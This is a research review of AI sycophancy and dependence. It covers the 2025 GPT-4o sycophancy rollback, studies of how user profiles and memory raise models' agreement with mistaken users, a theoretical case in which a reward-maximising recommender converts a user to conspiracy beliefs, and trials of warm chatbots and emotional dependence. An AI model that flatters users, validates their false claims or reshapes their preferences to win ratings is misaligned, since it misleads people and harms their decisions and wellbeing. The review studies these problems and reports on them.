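The best-known real case involved GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI began releasing an update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong and, late that night, changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

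OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, gave a more complicated explanation. The GPT‑4o update combined several changes, including ones to user feedback and memory, that had each looked beneficial separately. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had probably made the sycophancy worse.

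OpenAI was less sure about memory. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. It called its explanation an early assessment and did not report a test that removed the changes one at a time, so we do not know how much of the problem came from the thumbs data.

OpenAI's standard tests looked good before the launch, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small group of users who tried the update also seemed to like it, but this trial was unlikely to expose a flaw in the thumbs data because thumbs ratings were among its measures. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response, a decision it later called wrong.

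After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to block releases over behaviour problems even when user trials went well. It also planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight and to let users choose from several personalities. This option gives people more control over tone, but it doesn't protect those who would choose a sycophantic personality.

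OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) that it cared more about whether users had done what they came for than about how much time they spent. It also pays attention to whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, which it regards as a sign of usefulness. But people also return to products they find hard to give up.

The GPT-4o update was mainly a failure of a shared reward, since everyone got the same model. This probably helped OpenAI catch it within days. An update that flattered only one user in fifty would have drawn fewer complaints and changed the average ratings much less.

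### When the system changes what the user wants

In the simulated shop, ratings were a poor guide to whether customers had got what they wanted. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, consider a harder problem, in which the system changes what people want. In one of their examples, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, and the first one he sees earns the system −100. But it also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each further one at +100. If doing nothing earns 0, showing him conspiracy theories for T steps earns

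−100 + 100(T − 1) = 100(T − 2).

The total is positive from the third step onwards, so a system that maximises Bob's ratings over three or more steps will convert him. His later ratings will be sincere and may accurately reflect how satisfied he is.

It is not obvious which of Bob's preferences the system should serve. If it serves the preferences he had at the start, it will protect him in this example. But if he already believed in conspiracies when the system learned his preferences, it would keep serving those preferences even after he changed his mind. If it serves his final preferences, any influence on him counts as a success as long as he ends up approving of it.

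Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives and find that each can either encourage influence that people would not want or prevent the system from doing much. The most cautious one permits only behaviour that every possible version of the user would consider at least as good as having no system, which in Bob's case leaves the system doing nothing. Banning all influence would not work either, because people use tutors and therapy chatbots in order to change.

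### Would longer-term ratings solve the problem?

One proposed solution is for companies to ask people for ratings later, once they know how things turned out. Liang and colleagues tested this in the simulated shop by showing the raters a simulated outcome of the purchase before they gave a rating. Both satisfaction and the purchase score rose during training. The simulation did not rely on what the chatbot had said about the products, so the chatbot could no longer gain by misdescribing them. The method also improved both measures in a study with human participants.

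Waiting to collect ratings can help with other mistakes too. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which attracts attention at first but reduces trust later. A system that looks only one step ahead will choose clickbait, but planning further ahead prevents this. Similarly, if people come to like a flattering assistant less over a month, ratings from the end of the month would reflect this.

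The customer who wanted an 8K television still wants one when it arrives, so the later rating is based on the same standard. Bob, however, gives his later rating by a new standard that he got from the system. A longer planning horizon makes things worse for Bob, because converting him brings no net gain in reward over one or two steps but does over three. Carroll and colleagues prove more generally that a system planning far enough ahead will permanently change a user's preferences if the changed user would give higher average ratings in the long run than the unchanged user ever could. A longer horizon also allows kinds of influence that take many steps.

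Considered judgements are also expensive to collect, so a company may instead measure whether people keep using the product. Han and colleagues found that when the share of answers with a heart on a user's first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. This is only a correlation, and the researchers suspected that excessive friendliness could reduce engagement in the long run. Still, a company that looked only at second-week use would have had little reason to question hearts as a training target.

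Later ratings are most useful when the outcome is easy to check and the user's goals stay the same, but they cannot show whether the system changed those goals. Carroll and colleagues define influence as a departure from how a person's preferences would have developed without the system, so measuring it requires comparing users with people who did not use the system.

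## How profiles and memory make a model agree with its user

Training on user approval changes a model's weights, but a model can also become more agreeable without such a change, because of what the system puts in its prompt. OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect from memory when it explained the failed GPT-4o update. Researchers have since tested for one by giving models profiles, extracted memories and whole chat histories. Most found more agreement, but the results differ in size and sometimes direction, partly because the studies count different things as agreement.

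### What counts as agreeing too much

Suppose Marta tells her assistant that her manager has cut her shifts out of spite, that she will resign tonight, and that she doesn't have to work her notice period. The assistant could acknowledge that losing shifts is stressful, which validates her feelings and does no harm. It could help her write her resignation letter without asking whether the manager had another reason, which accepts her framing. Or it could confirm that she owes no notice, which is a factual claim and may cost her money if wrong. An answer can do any one of these without the others, so a study that counts sympathetic phrases may get a different result from one that counts errors.

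Bhattacharjee and colleagues, working at Meta, count agreement as sycophantic only when a model validates a claim, preference or self-assessment that calls for correction, qualification or resistance. Annotations written in advance record whether each user's claim is valid. A grading model then places the answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. An answer can be sycophantic because of what it leaves out. In one of their examples, a user plans to borrow $50,000 to invest in cryptocurrency, brushes off the assistant's warning and asks for help finding a good rate. An answer that drops the warning and compares lenders is sycophantic, even if everything in it is true.

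The grader matched the majority of three human annotators on 275 of 299 answers. It marked the other 24 as inappropriate agreement when the majority did not, so the absolute rates may be somewhat too high. The differences between conditions are more reliable, since the same grader scored every condition.

### What a profile does

The Meta experiment tested 14 models on messages from 953 invented people, with the user's own profile, someone else's or none. Each message relied on something about its sender, such as a professional credential or a reputation for good deeds, that would make disagreement awkward. In one, a high school student has built a college essay around an unsupported statistic about campus housing and mental health. The application is due in three days, and the student asks whether the essay is on the right track.

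| What the model received before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The user's own profile | +6.97 |
| Someone else's profile | +0.35 |
| A long conversation about maths, science and coding | −1.45 |
| A long conversation with the user | +1.70 |
| A long conversation with someone else | +2.2 |
| The user's profile, then the technical conversation | +2.42 |
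| The user's profile, then a long conversation with the user | +3.53 |

The small rise with someone else's profile could be due to chance. With the user's own profile, all 14 models became more sycophantic, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). A model's rate without a profile poorly predicted how much the rate would rise with one. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed inappropriately with nearly half of the messages without a profile, and adding one raised its rate by only about 2.4 points, while GPT-4o's rate rose from 28% to 46%.

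The wording of the message mattered more than the profile. Without any profile, the average rate was 34.2% when the user seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% when the user invited it.

The effect in ordinary use may well differ from the 7 points measured in the experiment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues think their figures probably overstate it, because invented people express their preferences more clearly and consistently than real ones. The design may also have favoured the matched profile. If a message appeals to the sender's credentials, a profile that confirms them gives the model a reason to defer, though a bad one. But the effect could be larger in ordinary use if agreement builds up over a conversation, which the experiment could not test because each model answered a single fixed message.

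None of the messages contained a valid claim, so the experiment cannot show whether a model becomes more agreeable about everything or worse at telling good claims from bad ones.

### Raters and automated judges

The other two parts of the Meta paper concern training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded about 41,800 examples from three public datasets in which people had chosen between answers. Most often, the chosen and rejected answers were equally agreeable. Where they differed, people tended to pick the more agreeable one, by a net margin of 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF (crowdworkers choosing the more helpful answer), 8.6 in Chatbot Arena (public votes on rival models) and 1.5 in Community Alignment (annotators in five countries).

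Much of this preference for agreeable answers is harmless, because it also appears when the user is right. The datasets differ in the cases that matter, where users made invalid claims about morals or other people. In these cases, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one. A developer could therefore reduce the training pressure towards agreement by choosing different raters or rebalancing the data. The researchers did not train models on these datasets, so they could not measure how much of the preference a model would learn.

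Developers can also replace human raters with a language model that scores answers against written criteria. In one study, researchers asked a model to write such criteria for values like supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. Some of the criteria directly rewarded agreement. Those for social harmony favoured answers that left out a contentious correction, even when the user had the facts wrong.

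The researchers then trained a small Llama model on criteria that stressed each of 20 values, and separately on criteria that stressed the opposite of each value. After 1,000 training steps, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.88% for the values, 36.93% for their opposites and 37.89% for neutral criteria. The gap between values and opposites grew from 0.34 points after ten steps to 2.95 after 1,000. But the researchers had picked these values because they seemed likely to favour agreement. When they used 20 values chosen at random, inappropriate agreement was sometimes higher for the value and sometimes higher for its opposite.

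Criteria chosen to produce sycophancy added about 2 points compared with neutral ones, while a profile added 7 without any training. The comparison is rough because the first figure comes from one small model and the second from 14 mostly larger ones. Longer training might also have widened the 2-point gap.

### Real conversation histories

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used conversations from 38 students at US colleges, who each sent an average of 90 messages over two weeks to a chatbot that ran on GPT-4.1 Mini. The researchers then asked five models about ten everyday conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it did not even hint that the user had done something wrong. Such answers can affect other people too, since users who hear that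 they did nothing wrong have less reason to apologise.

Each model answered with no context, with a student's full conversation history, and with a memory profile that a model had condensed from that history.

| Model | Rate with no context | Change with full history, in points | Change with memory profile, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
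| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

Both experiments tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the choice of model cannot explain why a profile added 45 points here and about 2.4 in the Meta experiment. One likely reason is that Jain and colleagues gave the model an instruction to personalise its answer along with the profile. They suspect that such instructions matter more than the information about the user, which would also explain why the full histories had much less effect on three of the models. The scoring also differed. The Meta experiment scored whether an answer challenged a particular claim, whereas this one scored whether it found some fault with the user.

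The two studies also found different effects from long conversations that have nothing to do with the user. In the Meta experiment, these conversations slightly reduced sycophancy, but in Jain and colleagues' study they raised it by 5 points for GPT-4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15 for Llama 4 Scout. The Meta conversation consisted of technical problems, while Jain and colleagues used general information and writing tasks, which may have made the models less exacting. The Llama figure is also doubtful, because the model produced gibberish after many of the long conversations, and the researchers had to discard 55% of its unrelated ones.

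Jain and colleagues separately measured perspective sycophancy, where a model slants an explanation towards the user's viewpoint without openly agreeing. Students rated how closely explanations of ten political topics matched their own views. Giving the model the conversation history made no significant difference on average, but the match was closer when the model had correctly inferred the student's politics. This kind of sycophancy therefore depends on accurate information about the user, whereas the models could flatter someone without much of it.

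### More sympathy, but sometimes more challenge

A model can become warmer without changing its position to agree with the user. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) tested nine models with and without a short description of an invented user. Another model then compared the two answers. If personalisation had no effect, the personalised answer would score higher in 50% of pairs.

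On requests for personal advice, the personalised answer was more emotionally validating in 65.8% of pairs and hedged more in 70.0%. But it was more accepting of the user's framing in only 26.8%, so the models also became more likely to question how the user had described the problem. On moral conflicts, the personalised answer was more validating in 63.8% of pairs, while acceptance of the framing stayed about the same (50.9%). In debates, where the user agreed or disagreed with a position the model had taken, the personalised answer was more open to the user's opinion in 70.4% of pairs. These percentages show how often one answer outscored the other, not by how much.

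Kelley and Riedl took their moral conflicts from the same Reddit forum as Jain and colleagues, but found no change in how much blame the models assigned to the user. Jain and colleagues kept a first-person question such as "Was I wrong?", while Kelley and Riedl rewrote the posts in neutral language and asked whether "the user" was justified. Kelley and Riedl also gave no instruction about how to use the description. Either difference could explain the conflicting results, but neither study tested them separately.

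The descriptions in this experiment were random, but they probably worked as matched profiles because Kelley and Riedl had removed personal details from the questions, so nothing in the questions contradicted them. The mismatched profiles in the Meta experiment, by contrast, had almost no effect. In a control, Kelley and Riedl replaced the description with neutral text, which had no significant effect. Age, gender and similar facts were enough to make the one model they tested more likely to accept the user's opinion.

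### The position of the profile

Several mechanisms could explain these results, and the simplest is the distance between the profile and the question. In the Meta experiment, the profile added 6.97 points when it came directly before the question. With about 32,000 tokens of technical conversation in between, it added 3.87 points compared with the same conversation without a profile. With an equally long conversation with the user in between, it added only 1.82 points.

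The technical conversation contained nothing about the user, so its effect suggests that a profile loses influence as more text separates it from the question. The drop after a personal conversation probably also occurred because the model had already learned much of the profile's content from that conversation. If so, people are most exposed at the start of a new chat, when the model has nothing to read but the profile.

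### What memory systems leave out

Memory systems usually store short statements rather than whole conversations. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) built a test called MIST to measure the effect of this. They simulated conversations in which a user expressed a misconception about science, medicine or morals, then asked a model a related multiple-choice question. The model received either the full conversation or the memories that a commercial system had extracted from it. The researchers counted how often a model switched to the user's wrong answer on questions it answered correctly without any context.

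GPT-5.2 switched its answer on 5.7% of the moral questions when it had the full conversation. With memories from the three systems tested, it switched on 18.1% (Zep), 34.3% (MemOS) and 41.2% (Mem0). On science and medicine questions, the rate rose much less, from 1.1% to between 2.6% and 3.7%. The moral questions had only two options and came from dilemmas on which most people agree.

The main cause seems to be that extraction keeps the user's opinion and discards the assistant's reply. If a user argues that it is fine to read a partner's messages and the assistant explains why it isn't, the system may store only "User thinks reading a partner's messages is acceptable." With Mem0, which stored an average of 1.3 memories per moral conversation, the share of questions on which models switched their answers fell only from 43.7% when the assistant had supported the user to 42.1% when it had argued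 back. With Zep, which seems to keep more of the assistant's side, the rate fell from 24.8% to 15.7%. When the user accepted the correction, Mem0's rate dropped to 6.9%, presumably because the retraction was in the user's own words.

The way a conversation is presented to a model also affects how often it switches its answer. When Bensal and colleagues gave models the full conversation in a plain prompt, the models switched their answers on 12.6% of the moral questions, compared with 21.4% when the same conversation appeared in the prompt normally used for memories. This fits Jain and colleagues' suspicion about instructions to personalise. Shortening the text does not seem to be a problem in itself, since summaries of very different lengths produced similar rates.

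Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MemSyco-Bench*, found less reason to prefer full conversations. On factual questions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash followed the user's mistaken belief in 32.67% of cases when it had the full conversation, about the same as with the best of seven memory systems. The two studies may differ because a full conversation helps only if it contains a correction, and the assistant in most of the MIST conversations tried to be accurate. When Bensal and colleagues had the assistant support the user's mistake instead, the rate with the full conversation rose from 6.1% to 15.5%.

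Better retrieval would solve only part of the problem. Xiang and colleagues traced the errors that a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, made with three of the systems, and found that 61–62% occurred after the system had retrieved the relevant memory. The model then used that memory wrongly, for instance by favouring a laptop the user was fond of over one with better specifications.

*OP-Bench* shows how readily models use memories that are irrelevant to the question. Its 1,700 items test for irrelevant personal references and repetitive answers as well as sycophancy. Adding memory lowered models' overall scores by 26.2–61.1%, but more than half of the items test repetition, so the overall figure is a poor measure of agreement. On the items that test factual sycophancy, which are more informative, GPT-4o mini scored 81 out of 100 without memory and between 38 and 44 with it. Memory systems retrieved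 something even when the question had nothing to do with the user, and models gave each token of memory more than twice as much attention as each token of the question. Attention, the weight a model gives to different parts of its input, is only a rough guide to what determines an answer.

An assistant that relies on memory can also override the user. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) distinguishes sycophancy from cases where an assistant follows what it has inferred from past chats instead of the user's current instruction. For example, an assistant might keep giving short answers because it has inferred that a user prefers them, even after the user asks for a full explanation. A test for excessive agreement would not detect this mistake.

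### Role expectations

Kelley and Riedl propose that a model infers a role from the conversation and that personal information about the user strengthens that role. An adviser should diagnose the problem, so details about the user give the model grounds to question the user's account. A peer in a debate should get on with the other person, so the same details give the model more reason to avoid disagreeing. This would explain why personalisation made models more independent as advisers and less independent as debate peers.

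The evidence for this is indirect, because the advice and debate tasks differed in more than the model's role. In the debates the user declared agreement or disagreement, while the requests for advice had been stripped of most personal detail. A better test would keep the question the same and change only the role. The Meta experiment offers some support, since a long personal conversation raised agreement even when it was with someone else. A conversation that was about 10% personal raised agreement about as much as one that was 50% personal. This looks more like the model switching to a sociable style than gradually learning about the user.

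Kelley and Riedl also ran ten-round debates between two copies of one model. Describing the opponent to the defending copy did not make it abandon its position more often. When the opponent also drew on invented personal experience in its arguments, the odds that the defender switched sides were about 2.4 times as high as with ordinary arguments. In this case the model was responding to a different kind of argument, which a user could also make to a model without any personalisation.

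### Fixes and their costs

Bensal and colleagues tried three changes to Mem0, the system with the highest rates, and checked each against a separate test of long-term recall.

| Change to Mem0 | Switched to the user's wrong moral answer | Correct on the recall test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0% | 73.6% |
| Warning that memories may contain opinions or misconceptions | 26.5% | 72.6% |
| Extracting memories from the assistant's messages too | 20.3% | 75.2% |
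| Replacing the memories with a summary of both sides | 12.8% | 75.7% |

The last two changes improved both measures, but they have drawbacks that the recall test does not measure. To make Mem0 read the assistant's messages, the researchers labelled them as the user's, so the system often recorded the mistake and its correction as one contradictory opinion held by the user. Their summaries had no way to reconcile new information with old, and would probably become less reliable as conversations accumulated. Even with the summaries, the rate was about twice the 6.1% found with the full conversation.

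Other attempts had a sharper trade-off. Xiang and colleagues told DeepSeek-V4-Flash to use memory only when appropriate. When the model had the full conversation, this instruction raised its accuracy by 31.6% on questions where a memory conflicted with evidence, but lowered it by 13–21% on questions where the model should have used the memory. It slightly lowered average accuracy across the five tasks for each of the three memory systems they tried. Asking the model "Are you sure?" lowered average accuracy more, by 9.9–27.7%.

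*OP-Bench* tested five ways of filtering or compressing memories after retrieval. The more effective methods improved scores on the benchmark by up to 20%, but reduced performance on a recall test by up to 8.5%. The methods that left recall intact improved benchmark scores by no more than 6.7%, and none of the five came close to the scores of a model without memory.

The fixes that avoided this trade-off changed what the system stored. Fixes that instructed the model to treat its memories cautiously, or filtered memories after they were stored, tended to suppress useful memories along with harmful ones. This is a reason to concentrate on extraction, although Bensal and colleagues tested their changes on only one system. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest withholding the profile when a task calls for factual correction, but did not test this. The system would first have to recognise such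 tasks, and a request like Marta's mixes a factual question with a personal one.

### Applying the sorting rule

Sycophancy counts as an amplified harm under the rule set out earlier. In the Meta experiment, about 6.6 of the 7 extra points depended on the profile being the user's own.

The effect of personalisation varies between models and between kinds of agreement. Jain and colleagues measured no effect on GPT-5.1, though with 38 students and ten scenarios they could have missed a small one. Kelley and Riedl's results suggest that personalisation makes models less likely to accept the user's framing when giving personal advice. Kelley and Riedl also found more emotional validation in most models, but this is harmful only when it leads people to a false conclusion or a bad decision.

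Memory clearly made models more sycophantic in both Bensal and colleagues' study and *OP-Bench*. But neither tested models with a stranger's memories, so some of the increase might have occurred with anyone's memories in the prompt.

A model needs a memory to defer to an opinion from an earlier chat, but it can reach the same wrong answer without one. With no memory, DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave the answer that matched the user's mistaken belief on 18.67% of Xiang and colleagues' factual questions. With the seven memory systems, it did so on between 32% and 43%. Memory therefore makes the assistant's mistakes more likely to be ones its users already believe.

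## Dependence, compulsive use and over-reliance

To study dependence, researchers have to give people an assistant and follow them for weeks, whereas they can test for sycophancy without any users. They also have to decide what counts as dependence, because people use the word for habits that do very different amounts of harm.

### Heavy use, dependence, over-reliance and addiction

Suppose Marta, the nurse, consults her assistant thirty times a day. This is heavy use, but it may only mean that she finds the assistant helpful. She would be emotionally dependent if she could not settle after a bad shift without talking to it and had stopped calling her sister. She would be over-reliant if she copied a drug dose from it without checking the chart, even if she had never used it before. A clinician would consider addiction only if she had lost control of her use and continued despite serious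 harm to her health, work or relationships.

Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, describe a similar way to tell problematic use from frequent use, which is to look for negative consequences, loss of control and the displacement of activities the person values. The number of hours someone spends does not, by itself, show whether any of these is present.

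| Pattern | What marks it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy use | Frequency or time | Common |
| Emotional dependence | Distress without the assistant, or use that displaces people and activities | Mild signs in a large trial; severe cases seem rare |
| Over-reliance | Accepting answers without the checking they need | Visible in real conversations, at low rates in their severe forms |
| Clinical addiction | Loss of control and continued use despite serious harm | Individual accounts that resemble it, but no good estimate of how common it is |

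### Wanting something without liking it

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish liking, the pleasure a person gets from an experience, from wanting, the drive to seek it out again. The two usually go together, but a gambler, for example, may feel a growing urge to play while enjoying each game less.

The distinction matters for anyone who judges an assistant by how often people return to it, as OpenAI partly does, because a return visit shows only that the person wanted to come back.

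A gap between wanting and liking isn't always a bad sign. In a long friendship or marriage, the early excitement fades while the attachment deepens, but people don't usually call that dependence because both of them benefit from the relationship. Researchers therefore also have to examine what users get from using the model.

### Four weeks with a warm or cold chatbot

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested whether how much people want to use a chatbot can diverge from how much they like it. They recruited 2,028 UK adults, matched to the census on age, gender and race, to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

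The chatbot ran on Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta. The researchers changed its manner by training a steering vector, a list of numbers that can be added to or subtracted from the model's internal calculations. Adding the vector made the replies relationship-seeking, with jokes, professed feelings, claims of personal experience and interest in the user. Subtracting it made them cold and formal. The researchers used five settings, from −1 (coldest) through 0 (the model's default) to +1 (warmest). They chose the vector over a prompt instruction, which would have been simpler, because users can persuade a model to ignore an instruction. In simulated tests, users could not override the vector this way.

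The researchers also randomised whether people discussed personal and emotional topics or UK policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. A separate group of 1,506 people had one conversation and answered further questions about a month later. The researchers did not assign people to the two groups at random, so comparisons between the groups are weaker evidence than comparisons within them.

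Participants found the warm models more engaging than the cold ones, but never more helpful. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the warm models 11 points more engaging after the first conversation, but only 4 points more after the twentieth, because they tired of the warm models and slowly came to like the cold ones more. A company that collected ratings after one conversation would therefore overestimate how much its users will like a warm assistant a month later.

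Participants' desire for the conversations, by contrast, grew over the month. Each week they reported their separation distress, or how sad they felt that the week's conversations were over. It averaged 6 points higher with warm models, and it rose in every condition, fastest with the warm ones. Participants' feeling that the chatbot understood them declined, again fastest with warm models, though it remained higher with them on average. People who had used warm models also ended the month 5.8 points more inclined to seek AI company in future, but a single conversation had no such effect a month later.

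These effects were strongest at +0.5 and weaker at +1, perhaps because people found the warmest model off-putting. When Kirk and colleagues rated 100 commercial and open models on the same scale, the median 2025 release scored about +0.28, so ordinary assistants are already fairly close to the setting that produced the most attachment.

Users got little in return. Warm models lifted people's mood by about 2.5 points straight after a conversation, but this advantage shrank over the month, and the models had no measurable effect on emotional or social health. People who discussed emotional topics finished with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with the single-conversation group, the policy group had improved and the emotional group had not changed. The emotional conversations may therefore have left people no worse off than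 before, but without a benefit they could have had from other conversations.

### How many people showed signs of dependence?

The researchers then sorted participants by whether their liking for the chatbot and their separation distress had gone up or down over the month. Both rose for 45.2% of participants and both fell for 18.1%. For another 13.8%, liking rose but separation distress did not. For the remaining 23.0%, separation distress rose while liking fell, which the researchers regard as a sign that dependence is forming.

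To compare conditions they used the number needed to harm, an epidemiological measure of how many people have to face a risk for one more of them to be affected:

NNH = 1 / (rate with the risk − rate without it).

The figure was 23 for warm models compared with cold ones, which corresponds to a difference of about 4.3 percentage points. It was also 23 for emotional topics compared with political ones, and 11 for warm models discussing emotional topics compared with cold models discussing political ones.

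The 23% counts every participant whose liking fell and whose sadness rose, however slightly, so it does not mean that almost a quarter of them were dependent. The published odds ratios also imply that roughly 21% of people with cold models showed the pattern, compared with 25% of those with warm ones. Even among people who debated policy with a cold model, the rate was around 18%, and it seems unlikely that so many of them were becoming dependent. Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, and some of it may have been about the end of a paid study that 93% of participants said they had enjoyed.

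The differences between conditions are more informative than the total, since the study ended in the same way for everyone. They suggest that a warm manner modestly increases the early signs of dependence, though the tests looked for a difference in only one direction, which makes a significant result easier to obtain. Sycophancy may explain part of the increase. In separate tests, steering the model from slightly beyond the coldest setting to slightly beyond the warmest raised its sycophancy from 36.9% to 88.6%, so the warm models probably also agreed with people more.

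### Memory made little difference

For half of the participants, GPT-4o summarised each conversation, recording facts about the user, their preferences and emotions, the advice they had received and anything the chatbot had said about itself. The chatbot received these summaries in its prompt with an instruction to use them. When asked whether the chatbot seemed to remember earlier conversations, these participants gave an average score of 83.6 out of 100, compared with 33.0 for the other half.

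| Outcome | Warm compared with cold | Memory compared with no memory |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 points | No significant effect |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 points | No significant effect |
| How helpful it was | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Emotional and social health | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| More like a friend than a tool | +14.5 points | +3.0 points |
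| How conscious AI assistants seem | +11.0 points | +4.5 points |

Kirk and colleagues describe the effects of memory across the trial as mostly null. The trial was large enough that they would almost certainly have detected an effect of memory as large as the effect of manner. About 1,000 people used a model with memory and 1,000 used one without, and the margin of error on the friend rating was plus or minus 2.5 points.

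Even among people whose chatbot had no memory, those with a warm model rated it 13.2 points more personalised than those with a cold one. People seem to take friendliness as a sign that the system knows them. A survey that links dependence to how personalised users feel their assistant is may therefore be measuring warmth.

Memory made people see the chatbot as more like a friend and AI assistants in general as more conscious. These effects were smaller than those of a warm manner, and over four weeks they came with no difference in liking or well-being.

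### Is chat-history memory a fair test?

It is a fair test of one change, adding a record of past chats to an otherwise unchanged chatbot. The main commercial assistants work roughly this way.

But each participant's chatbot kept one warmth setting for the whole month, however the participant reacted. On average, attachment was highest at moderate warmth, though the level that produces the most attachment presumably differs from person to person. A system that learned from each user's responses could find that level and stay there. Personalisation would then affect attachment through warmth, the one factor that clearly mattered, but the trial does not show how large that effect would be.

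Researchers also paid participants to attend on a fixed weekday schedule, so the trial could not test whether memory would make them return more often or talk for longer. Growing use is part of dependence, but the trial had only indirect measures of it, such as stated intentions and an optional goodbye at the end.

People may value a chatbot's memory most when they are about to lose it. Namvarpour and colleagues analysed 3,930 Reddit posts about companion chatbots, all classified by a model as relevant to teenagers. Writers described memory as part of a shared past, and they experienced forgotten details, model updates and outages as damage to a relationship. They felt guilt or grief even though they knew the companion was artificial. The researchers had searched for posts about attachment and overuse, so the sample can't show how common these feelings are. The posts do suggest that memory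 could keep people using a product they no longer enjoy because they don't want to lose it. A trial would miss this effect if the comparison group never had a chatbot with memory.

*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) argues that emotional dependence can develop from routine use, and that personalisation and companies' business models add to it. Its most direct evidence is a trial by Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, which did not vary personalisation. For four weeks, 981 people had personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations with ChatGPT, which used text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice. None of these conditions had a significant effect on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use.

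People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, regardless of condition. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used it more. The trial cannot distinguish these explanations, because participants chose how much to use the chatbot and there was no group without it. Each of the nine combinations of voice and topic also had only about 109 people, so Fang and colleagues could have missed effects as small as those in the UK trial.

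### How common is emotional reliance?

In the survey before the UK trial, 33% of participants had turned to AI for company or comfort in the past year, 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Most had used general assistants such as ChatGPT rather than dedicated companion apps.

Signs of strong reliance are much rarer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites OpenAI's estimates that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users and 0.03% of messages show possible emotional reliance on the chatbot. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 800 million people use ChatGPT each week, so 0.15% would be at least 1.2 million people. The estimate covers only what users reveal in their messages, so it could miss people who have stopped seeing friends but never mention it.

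Some of the rare cases are very serious. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) attributes 54 of 695 reported incidents to unhealthy emotional or cognitive dependency, and in 49 of those the reliance grew out of confiding in or consulting the system. In one case, a 14-year-old boy became intensely attached to a Character.AI companion over ten months, withdrew from family and friends, and died by suicide in February 2024. A lawsuit later alleged that the chatbot had fuelled his attachment. Reported incidents can show that such harm happens but not how often, and a trial with a general sample of adults reveals little about people as vulnerable as he was. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) adds that emotional dependence on AI companions often occurs alongside harm within the relationship itself.

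### Handing over judgement

Over-reliance on advice is easier to detect, because a conversation can show someone asking what to do and then doing it. Sharma and colleagues, a team led from Anthropic, used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead people to form false beliefs, make moral judgements that were not their own, or act in ways that did not reflect their values.

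Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude confirmed a delusion or made something up, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe cases of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and 5% of those about health, but less than 1% of those about software. Some users asked for complete messages to send to partners, including emojis and how many hours to wait before sending. A few later said they regretted it and that the message "wasn't me".

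The researchers also graded users' reliance on the assistant, from mild (checking with it out of habit) to severe (saying they could not get through the day without it). Conversations with more reliance were more likely to distort the user's beliefs, judgements or actions. Part of this link may come from the grading, since one model judged both reliance and distortion from the same text.

In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, the moderate and severe cases received a thumbs-up more often than average. Training on such ratings would reward the assistant for taking decisions away from people, repeating the problem behind the failed GPT-4o update. Cases became more frequent between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not tell whether the models, the users or the kind of people who leave ratings had changed.

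Deferring to an assistant is not harmful in itself. Sharma and colleagues compare it to seeing a doctor, where a patient gives up some control and usually benefits. It becomes harmful when the person ends up with false beliefs or acts against their own values, but a transcript seldom shows this. Each transcript in the study covers a single conversation, so the study cannot show whether people become more reliant over time. It also did not compare users of assistants with and without memory.

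### Losing skills, or never gaining them

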